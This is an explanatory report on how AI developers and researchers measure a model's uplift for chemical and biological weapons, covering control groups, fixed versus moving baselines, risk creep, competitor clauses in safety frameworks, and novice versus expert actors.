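Control groups are small or missing in some of Anthropic's other 2026 evaluations. Anthropic also called a second exercise with Mythos Preview an uplift trial, but it had no control group working without the model. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much it had helped.

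In a chemical trial of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and a control group of three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the control group but gave no figure, and a comparison with only three people is weak statistical evidence. The biological trial had five teams of three, and the system card describes no control group.

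In another exercise, teams of biologists and language model specialists worked on a defensive problem in plant disease. They finished in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. That baseline is a guess, because nobody did the work without AI. The exercise had no control group to show how much similar teams could produce in 16 hours with a search engine.

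Anthropic has less reason than before to run large novice trials on known weapons, because it already treats Mythos 5 as having reached its threshold for them and applies the corresponding safeguards. Its harder decisions concern novel weapons, for which it relies mainly on the opinions of a few specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold for novel weapons. But it objected that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons.

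### Trials in the laboratory

A written plan omits tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and struggle to put into words. If lacking this knowledge is the main obstacle for novices, a model could greatly improve their plans without bringing them any closer to a weapon.

Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no sign of uplift. This was partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The protocols were fairly basic, so a model had little room to help.

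*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience did a standard genetic engineering exercise with bacteria, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI reasoning model. With about ten participants, the researchers saw hints of a benefit from the model but no significant difference. Pilots of this size are mainly useful for testing whether a larger trial is feasible.

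Active Site's trial was about fifteen times as large. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is wide enough to include both a model that makes novices much less likely to succeed and one that more than doubles their success. The ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial also lies just inside it, although the two trials measured different things. The interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect worth planning a trial around.

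The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a companion survey in which superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and subject experts had expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

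The results for individual tasks favored the AI group more, with a higher success rate in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates grew to 17 percentage points and was statistically significant. This result deserves some caution because attendance is not random, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

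Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though the trial did not establish one.

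Participants with AI came to see it as less useful between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

Computer-based tests have found much larger uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A later analysis of Active Site's data suggests that hands-on skill explains only part of the gap.

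### Why the AI group failed at one task

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of what the AI group had asked the models and what it did next. The paper concentrated on a cloning task, which involves joining pieces of DNA. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method. They could do this entirely at a computer, where one would expect a language model to be most useful.

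In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

However, many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to find out what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. Only 29 could possibly have succeeded, and 12 of those did, so the success rate at the practical step was up to 41%, rather than 21%.

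Many of the failures thus came before any test of manual skill. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice and that vague or poorly written prompts made them less reliable. Cloning was the only task in which the AI group had a lower final success rate than the control group, so bad advice may have cancelled out some of the help the models gave elsewhere.

This matters for reading the trial today because models improve much faster than people's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

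That figure is probably too high. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more capable in the laboratory, so the others might have failed even with the right choice. The recount covers only the AI group, so it can't give a new estimate of uplift without the same recount for the control group. Completing this task is only one of the three requirements for success in the main outcome. Even if a model gives better advice, a novice may not ask the right question or follow the answer.

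The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them would change. Two of the models that participants could use, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the last weeks of the trial.

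The control group's results will go out of date more slowly. About 7% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks, and 55% learned to grow cells. Future trials that use the same tasks could be compared with these results, even if they still needed their own control groups.

### "Internet only" is not one condition

Control groups with the same description can differ a great deal in what their members could do. The table covers trials whose reports give group sizes and the time allowed.

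| Trial | People with the model / without | Time allowed | What the control group could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | 8 to 10 in each group | Up to two days | "Basic internet resources" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 / 11 | 16 hours within four days | Internet only |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 / 6 | 16 hours within three days | Internet only |
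| Active Site (2025) | 77 / 76 | 156 hours over eight weeks | Live web with AI tools blocked, read-only forums, no messaging |

The most obvious problem is that search results include AI-written answers, which Active Site blocked. If a trial leaves them on, its control group also has an AI model, probably a weaker one than the model under test, and the trial measures the difference between the two. "Basic internet resources" could mean search with or without these answers.

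Researchers can't block AI text in the same way once it is part of the web, because a firewall can't reliably detect whether someone used a chatbot to write a tutorial or forum answer. AI can therefore still influence the control group through this text, which might help them by explaining difficult material clearly or mislead them with confident mistakes.

Participants in the control group can also use a chatbot on their phones after they go home. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, in which the control group would probably have no way of obtaining the drug. Active Site prohibited study outside the sessions, but in an exit survey 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use of AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number could be higher, since people may not admit to breaking the rules.

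The effect of such contamination is simple to estimate. Let c be the share of the control group that secretly uses the model and gets its full benefit. The measured difference then shrinks to

$$U_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,U_{\text{difference}}$$

In the earlier example, 5% of novices succeed with search and 15% with the model. If a fifth of the control group cheats by using the model, its success rate rises to 7%. The measured difference falls from 10 percentage points to 8, and the ratio from 3 to about 2.1. The ratio falls by a larger proportion because cheating raises its small denominator. Cheating at the rate reported to Active Site would remove at most about a twentieth of the difference, so it can't explain the null result unless many more people cheated than reported it.

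The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group, providing restricted laptops and keeping the two groups apart. They also suggested offering an amnesty at the end, so that people who broke the rules can admit it without losing their pay. All of these measures are harder to carry out in long trials, though long trials are more realistic.

Restrictions on human contact, by contrast, can increase the measured uplift. In Active Site's trial, neither group could ask questions on a forum or message a friend who knew some biology, but the AI group could still ask a model. The measured uplift was therefore probably larger than it would have been if participants could consult other people. Active Site wanted to know how novices would manage without outside help, and somebody planning an attack might well avoid asking strangers. But the restriction is a choice about the baseline, and the label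 "internet only" omits it.

Time has a large effect too. Anthropic noted that the control group in its Opus 4.5 trial, which had four days, scored higher than the control group in an earlier trial of Opus 4, which had two. People using the models scored an average of 0.67 with Opus 4.5 and 0.50 with Opus 4, which Anthropic reported as 1.97 and 1.82 times the control scores. The control groups therefore scored about 0.34 and 0.27. Compared with the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of about 2.4, well over the threshold of 2. Anthropic correctly compared each model with the control group from its own trial, but somebody who reads only the ratios might conclude that Opus 4.5 was barely more helpful than Opus 4.

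### Nobody recreated the internet of 2021 or 2023

The control groups in these trials used the internet as it was at the time, with or without AI tools. None of the trials recreated the baseline in OpenAI's threshold, which is the tools available in 2021, or the one in Anthropic's former threshold, which is the online resources available in 2023.

A faithful reconstruction would be difficult. Researchers could limit participants to archived pages, but they would also need a search engine that ranked those pages as it did at the time, along with the videos, databases and forums that people used. Blocking chatbots during the trial also wouldn't remove what today's participants have already learned from them.

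Active Site's control group is probably the closest to OpenAI's baseline, because its participants could use the web but not chatbots. However, they had access to four more years of scientific papers, tutorials and videos than a novice in 2021, which would make the model's uplift look smaller. They were also banned from posting and messaging, which would make it look larger. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

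Blocking AI may have been stricter than Anthropic's former baseline required, since the online resources of 2023 arguably included ChatGPT. Active Site's participants also had only 156 hours, while the funded year in Anthropic's baseline would be about 2,000 hours of full-time work. Control groups seem to do better with more time, so a trial of a few days or weeks probably overstates uplift relative to a baseline of someone with a year.

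Old trials offer a partial solution to this problem. RAND ran its experiment in 2023, so its control group used the internet of that year. A developer could give the same tasks to new participants with a new model and compare their plans with those from 2023. This comparison would lose the main advantage of random assignment, because the two groups would differ in their members, their experience with AI, and perhaps their graders, but it could still be better than guessing. The same approach can't provide a 2021 baseline, because none of these trials goes back that far.

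The conclusions a developer can draw about a dated baseline therefore depend on the trial's result. If a model gives clear uplift over the web of 2025, it very probably gives uplift over the poorer web of 2021, unless the trial's restrictions on human help account for the difference. A null result doesn't show that the model gives no uplift over the 2021 web, because the control group may have benefited from material that didn't exist then. If the baseline is 2023 with chatbots included, a model that adds nothing to a web without AI is unlikely to add anything to one with an early ChatGPT, but a model that clearly helps people who have no AI may add much less for those who already had some.

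## What changes when a model is compared with earlier or rival models?

If the comparator resources include other AI models as well as a search engine, a new model's measured uplift can shrink to almost nothing.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a "pre-AI" baseline as one without modern AI systems and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with search, 13% with the best existing model and 15% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and 2 points over the post-AI baseline.

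Whether a baseline includes AI is a separate matter from whether it stays fixed. Developers have used all four combinations:

| | Fixed at a past date | No fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| **Without modern AI** | OpenAI: tools available in 2021 | Google DeepMind: a world without generative AI |
| **With AI** | Anthropic, for novel weapons: the best AI models of 2023 | Microsoft (2025): current tools, including open-weight models |

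Two of these baselines are in footnotes. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote to version 3.1 that "additional" harm, in all its misuse thresholds, means harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. The main wording doesn't state this baseline, and the footnote doesn't date it. Anthropic, in the footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, describes the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

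Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, although GPT-4 came out that year. "Pre-AI" is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer who uses the term has to specify which models it excludes.

### Previous, competing and downloadable models

A developer's previous model is the easiest comparison, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. It works well for deciding whether a new version differs enough to need a full assessment. But it doesn't measure how much help an attacker gets in total, so if the previous model was already dangerous, an equally dangerous successor will show no change.

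A competitor's model is much harder to use as a baseline. The help an attacker can get from it depends on its abilities and on how well its safeguards work, and outsiders usually know little about either. Williams and colleagues note that a company's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated, and that companies may keep some safeguards confidential. The competitor can also change the baseline without warning by fixing a weakness or withdrawing the model.

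Downloadable models don't have this problem, because anyone can test them and their developers can't recall them. However, testing a model as released may understate what an attacker can do with it, because further training can remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract through such training.

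The largest open-weight models are free to download, but running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a novice with a laptop may get little from them. That changes if a more capable group removes the safeguards and releases a version that ordinary users can run. A baseline that includes downloadable models should therefore specify which versions the reference actor could realistically use.

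Comparisons between open and closed models can also become circular. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend comparing open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models, while Microsoft compares its own models with open-weight ones. If the open and closed models are equally capable, both sides can report little marginal risk, however dangerous the models are. Concordia AI and Z.AI partly guard against this by recommending standardised evaluations for any open-weight release that matches the most capable closed models.

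### How risk creep works

To illustrate risk creep, suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards if a new model raises attackers' success rate by at least 5 percentage points over the previous model. With search alone, 5% of attackers succeed. The developer then releases five models, each of which adds 2 points. None of them triggers the stronger safeguards, but with the fifth model 15% of attackers succeed.

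| Release | Attackers who succeed | Gain over previous model | Gain over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 5% | – | – |
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

After five releases, three times as many attackers succeed, but no release has reached the 5-point trigger. If uplift were measured against search alone, the third release would have reached it.

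Measuring uplift as a ratio makes this worse. The first model multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and the fifth by only about 1.15, so each release looks safer than the last.

The result also depends on how often the developer releases models. A company that made the same progress but released one model instead of five would have a single 10-point increase and reach the trigger. A moving baseline gives an advantage to companies that divide progress into small steps, deliberately or not.

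Small steps are also harder to measure. A trial would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, but only about 140 for a rise from 5% to 15%. Even Active Site's laboratory trial was too small for either. A developer who compares each model only with the last one could run a careful trial every time and never find a significant difference.

The total rises in the same way if five companies each release one of the five models and compare it with the best model available. No company's own records would show more than a 2-point increase. In its June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum warned of this kind of risk creep, in which several models each add too little to cross a threshold.

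Developers can limit the problem and still compare models with each other. Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, rather than with the most recent version. In the example, if the developer had last done a full assessment before the first release, the third release would be 6 points higher than the model assessed then, which would prompt another full assessment. That assessment would use the baseline without generative AI, so the earlier gains would still count. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend periodic reviews of cumulative capability trends. Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which requires someone to track the total.

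### Crossing a threshold and choosing safeguards

Developers use baselines to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, which safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum calls the standards for these two decisions "enabling capability thresholds" and "acceptable development or deployment thresholds."

A developer can use different baselines to judge a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached a misuse threshold, but may consider rivals' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI similarly combines its 2021 baseline with a clause on rivals.

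Suppose 15% of novices succeed with a new model, and 15% also succeed with a rival's model that has no effective safeguards. If the developer includes the rival's model in the baseline when deciding whether the new model has crossed the threshold, uplift is zero and the new model has not crossed it. The developer might then never have to explain its choice of safeguards. If the developer considers the rival's model only when choosing safeguards, uplift is 10 points over a 5% baseline, and the new model may have crossed the threshold. The developer could still choose weaker safeguards, but it would first have to recognise that the model is dangerous.

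Keeping rival models out of the first decision is therefore valuable even if the final safeguards are the same, because it preserves a warning that governments and other developers can act on if the company publishes it.

In Meta's original framework, the first decision depended partly on rival models because of the "uniquely enable" condition. On a strict reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that condition. Courts have faced a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even if that owner had taken precautions, but some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

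### What the competitor clauses permit

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

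The clause has been controversial since OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change the clause.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI does not require itself to announce how much this affected the decision. The conditions in the main clause may therefore matter less than they appear to, if the group can reach a similar result through its ordinary review.

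Anthropic's rule used to resemble OpenAI's. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's and to press the US government to act.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. The analysis must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument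 plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

Anthropic's clause is stricter than OpenAI's in that it requires approval from above the chief executive and promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where Anthropic's marginal contribution is small. It is looser in that Anthropic's rules for marginal risk analysis no longer require safeguards stronger than the rival's.

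Comparisons with competitors can also require more caution from Anthropic. If it has a highly capable model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and will delay if necessary to do so. These two commitments don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it helps novices make weapons. A third, weaker commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

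Google DeepMind's provisions are the most permissive of the three. For misuse, the company may treat the marginal risk of a release as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept a lower level of security against theft than it recommends, for example if its security matches or exceeds that of similar models. These provisions don't require the company to make a public announcement or to have stronger safeguards than its rival.

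Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against risks from automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). That makes sense, because a rival's misaligned model doesn't make a developer's own model less dangerous.

### The argument for a moving baseline

The effect of releasing a model depends on what else is available at the time, which a fixed baseline does not reflect. If attackers can already download a model that gives them certain help, refusing to give the same help prevents little harm and may inconvenience many legitimate users.

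The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, defenders may patch a common software weakness, or a government may tighten controls on dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard fails to reflect such changes, which can make a danger smaller or larger. A developer that never updates its baseline could be protecting against an attack that no longer works.

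The Forum also argues that strict safeguards take money and time, so a careful company that adopts them may fall behind competitors that don't. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic found it could afford the safeguards for its main weapons threshold without help from others, but warned in February 2026 that safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

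Anthropic argues that if one company paused AI development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument has some force, but it holds only if the careful company does more good than harm by staying at the frontier. A company has strong commercial reasons to believe that about itself. Williams and colleagues also note that safety can bring commercial advantages, such as customers' trust, easier recruitment and early preparation for regulation. Unilateral safeguards do put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, but developers may overestimate its size.

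### The argument against

With a moving baseline, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. If one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may conclude that their own safeguards now achieve less and relax them. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and warn that a single company could start it suddenly. They also describe a slower version, in which companies weaken their safeguards in many small steps that each seem justified.

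Other industries rarely reason this way. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety requirements by pointing out that more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. Williams and colleagues found similar reasoning in biology, where work on a virus that many laboratories already handle may seem to add little risk. But biosecurity research is strictly regulated, which limits the total risk in a way that AI companies' voluntary policies don't.

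The European transport principle mentioned earlier, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, also uses a moving baseline. But a new train often replaces an old one, so the comparison tends to hold total risk steady or reduce it. A new AI model, by contrast, is usually added to the models already in use.

Comparison with rivals also creates a mathematical problem, because a developer's marginal risk can shrink when its rivals are more dangerous. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers with laboratories that do dangerous research on viruses. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become safer because its neighbours are careless. One commenter reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another objected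 with a case of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, where removing one developer lowers the total risk only from about 99% to 96%.

If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$$

If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a given harm, the total risk is 99.2%. Without the third developer, it would be 96%, so that developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total. Each developer can correctly make the same calculation, yet the three marginal contributions add up to less than 10 points. If each had a 1% chance instead, the contributions would add up to almost the total risk. Marginal analysis is therefore most misleading when the other developers are most dangerous, which is also when a company is most likely to use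 it.

The two sides disagree less about measurement than about what a company should do when others are reckless. Both accept that no single company can control the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current norm, and share enough information for others to compare their standards. This would stop a company from having weaker safeguards than its peers, but the norm could still fall if enough companies weakened their safeguards together.

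### Does matching a rival really add no risk?

Developers who relax safeguards to match a rival need to show that total risk stays about the same. Williams and colleagues examined this claim for misuse, assuming that both models have the same abilities. They gave a non-exhaustive list of three conditions for the claim to hold: attackers must know about the rival's unsafe model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra benefit from using both models together.

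A numerical example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose there are 100 potential attackers. With search alone, 5% succeed, and with either model, without safeguards, 15% succeed. Only 40 attackers know about the rival's model and can run it. The other 60 use the careful company's popular chatbot, whose safeguards stop it from helping them. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$40 \times 0.15 + 60 \times 0.05 = 9$$

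If the careful company now removes its safeguards, all 100 attackers have a 15% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks rises by two thirds, to 15, even though the new release offers nothing that the rival's model didn't. If using both models together raised the success rate of the original 40 attackers to 20%, the expected number would be 17. It would be 15 both before and after the release only if all 100 attackers could already use the rival's model and combining the two gave no benefit.

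Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, particularly if the evidence is not public. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed chatbot to an open-weight model that needs special equipment can be difficult. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. A skilled and well-funded group might satisfy the first two conditions fairly well, but the novices described in most biological thresholds probably wouldn't.

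The claim is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that lowers its standards exposes its own users to the same harm. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster, so adding the second roughly doubles the probability. Escaped models could also interact and make the danger worse.

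A company also has to establish that the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as it seems. Outsiders rarely have the information to do this for a closed model. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own Claude Opus 4, could not say definitively whether the model had passed the company's weapons threshold. A company can at least test a downloadable model's abilities directly, so a competitor clause limited to such models would be easier to apply honestly. The clause would still not account for attackers who don't know about the model or can't run it.

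### Estimating a baseline from historical records

For some kinds of crime, researchers can get a baseline without AI from historical records instead of a control group. The French non-profit SaferAI did this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine risk models for different kinds of attack.

Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

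$$H = N \times F \times P \times D$$

where N is the number of attackers, F the number of attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage from a success. Researchers estimate these quantities first without AI, using past incidents, case studies and experts' judgement, and then with it.

For example, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and a successful attack causes $500,000 of harm. That gives 20 successful attacks and $10 million of harm a year. If AI lets each group make 30 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, there are 45 successful attacks and $22.5 million of harm. A trial that measured only the success rate would show an uplift of one percentage point and leave out the extra attempts.

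Comparing every new model with the same baseline without AI makes risk creep visible. Researchers can still update that baseline for changes unrelated to AI, so it need not stay fixed in 2021. For instance, if companies adopt better backups and ransomware causes less damage, researchers can lower D in the estimates both with and without AI. This answers much of the objection that baselines without AI ignore a changing world.

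Historical records have gaps, however. Many victims don't report attacks, and investigators may never learn how many attempts failed. Recent records also include attackers who already used AI, so researchers must either use older data or estimate how much of the recent harm AI caused. SaferAI's estimates of AI's effect come from experts and from language models that simulate experts, and both had to infer real-world changes from benchmark scores. Those inferences could be wrong even if the historical baseline is accurate.

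Setting a baseline is much harder for biological weapons than for cybercrime, which produces enough incidents to estimate a rate. Biological attacks are rare, and mass-casualty attacks by non-state groups are rarer still. Researchers can study the few known attempts to learn where people failed, but they can't calculate a reliable success rate from them, so a baseline for such attacks would rest mainly on expert judgement.

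## What changes when the reference is a novice or an expert?

How much a model helps depends on who is using it. Safety frameworks and trials refer to four main kinds of actor, all loosely defined: people with no scientific background, people with a basic technical background, scientists with doctorates, and state weapons programmes.

People with no scientific background may not know what to ask a model or how to recognise a bad answer. Most biological thresholds instead start with people who have a basic technical background, which Anthropic illustrates with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That could describe a software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory or a biology graduate who has spent a year in one.

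The gap between a novice and an expert can be large. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner needs days to learn manual techniques under supervision, or weeks alone. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years to learn, and diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because the easier skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

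A person with a doctorate may still lack expertise in the specific area being tested. The biologists in Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had no background in weapons or biodefence.

Even without AI, state programmes have specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. Researchers cannot recruit such a programme for a trial, so the nearest substitutes are small teams of scientists who work on a problem for a couple of days.

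Uplift need not shrink steadily as expertise grows. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 also raised accuracy more for biologists with doctorates than for students, although neither gain was statistically significant.

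Trial volunteers may match none of these actors. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most of those who answered the written questions were in-person staff on hourly pay, and some participants had experience testing language models. They were probably better with chatbots than most novices and much less determined than someone planning an attack. Volunteers also work on a task that researchers chose, whereas an attacker can pick a route that suits their skills and equipment.

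### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody in the control group succeeds, so the ratio of success rates depends on one or two people. If 4 of 50 novices succeed with a model and 1 of 50 without it, the ratio is 4. It would be 2 if one more person in the control group had succeeded, and infinite if nobody had. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 35. The difference in success rates is steadier. It is 6 percentage points, and would be 4 or 8 if one person's result in the control group had been different.

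The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where people who already succeed most of the time have little room to improve, so even an excellent model adds few successes. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot probably had this problem, since the people with only the internet did so well.

Some researchers report an odds ratio, which can't run out of room at the top as an ordinary ratio can. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the success rate without the model and *q* the rate with it, then

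$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

An odds ratio of 4 means quite different things for different people:

| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.5 |
| Experts | 60% | 86% | 26 points | 1.4 |
| Leading experts | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 1.04 |

The model appears to help all three groups equally when measured by odds ratio, novices most when measured by the ordinary ratio, and experts most when measured by the difference. A developer that reports one of these measures for novices and another for experts can't say which group its model helps more. Researchers can also avoid the ceiling with experts by setting a harder task or measuring how much time the model saves.

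### Why a small gain for a capable group can matter more

State programmes may get less relative uplift than other actors because they are already highly capable. Chan and colleagues argue that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a programme combines it with specialist staff and advanced infrastructure.

The same model can raise a capable group's chance of success by more percentage points than a novice's. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice has a 30% chance at each. The novice's overall chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A model that raises one step to 90% increases it to about 0.7%. A capable group that lacks one specialist might have a 90% chance at four steps and 30% at the fifth, for an overall chance of about 20%. If the same model raises the fifth step to 90%, the group's chance becomes 59%.

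The ratio is 3 in both cases, but the novice gains half a percentage point while the group gains 39, because the novice can still fail at any of the four other steps.

The number of actors matters too. If 1,000 novices and 10 capable groups make an attempt, the model adds about five successes among the novices and four among the groups. The added danger from novices is then slightly greater, unless a capable group's success would do more damage. With only 100 novices, the groups would account for most of the added successes. So a developer can't tell from uplift data alone whether novices or capable groups are the greater danger.

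### Trials in which experts had the model

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain most of the recent evidence on experts. In April, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work on catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which meant information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4.

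The scale mixes two kinds of measurement. A score of 2 depends on how much time the rater saved, while a score of 3 or 4 depends on how the model compares with another adviser. A leading virologist and an ordinary one could reasonably give the same answer different scores.

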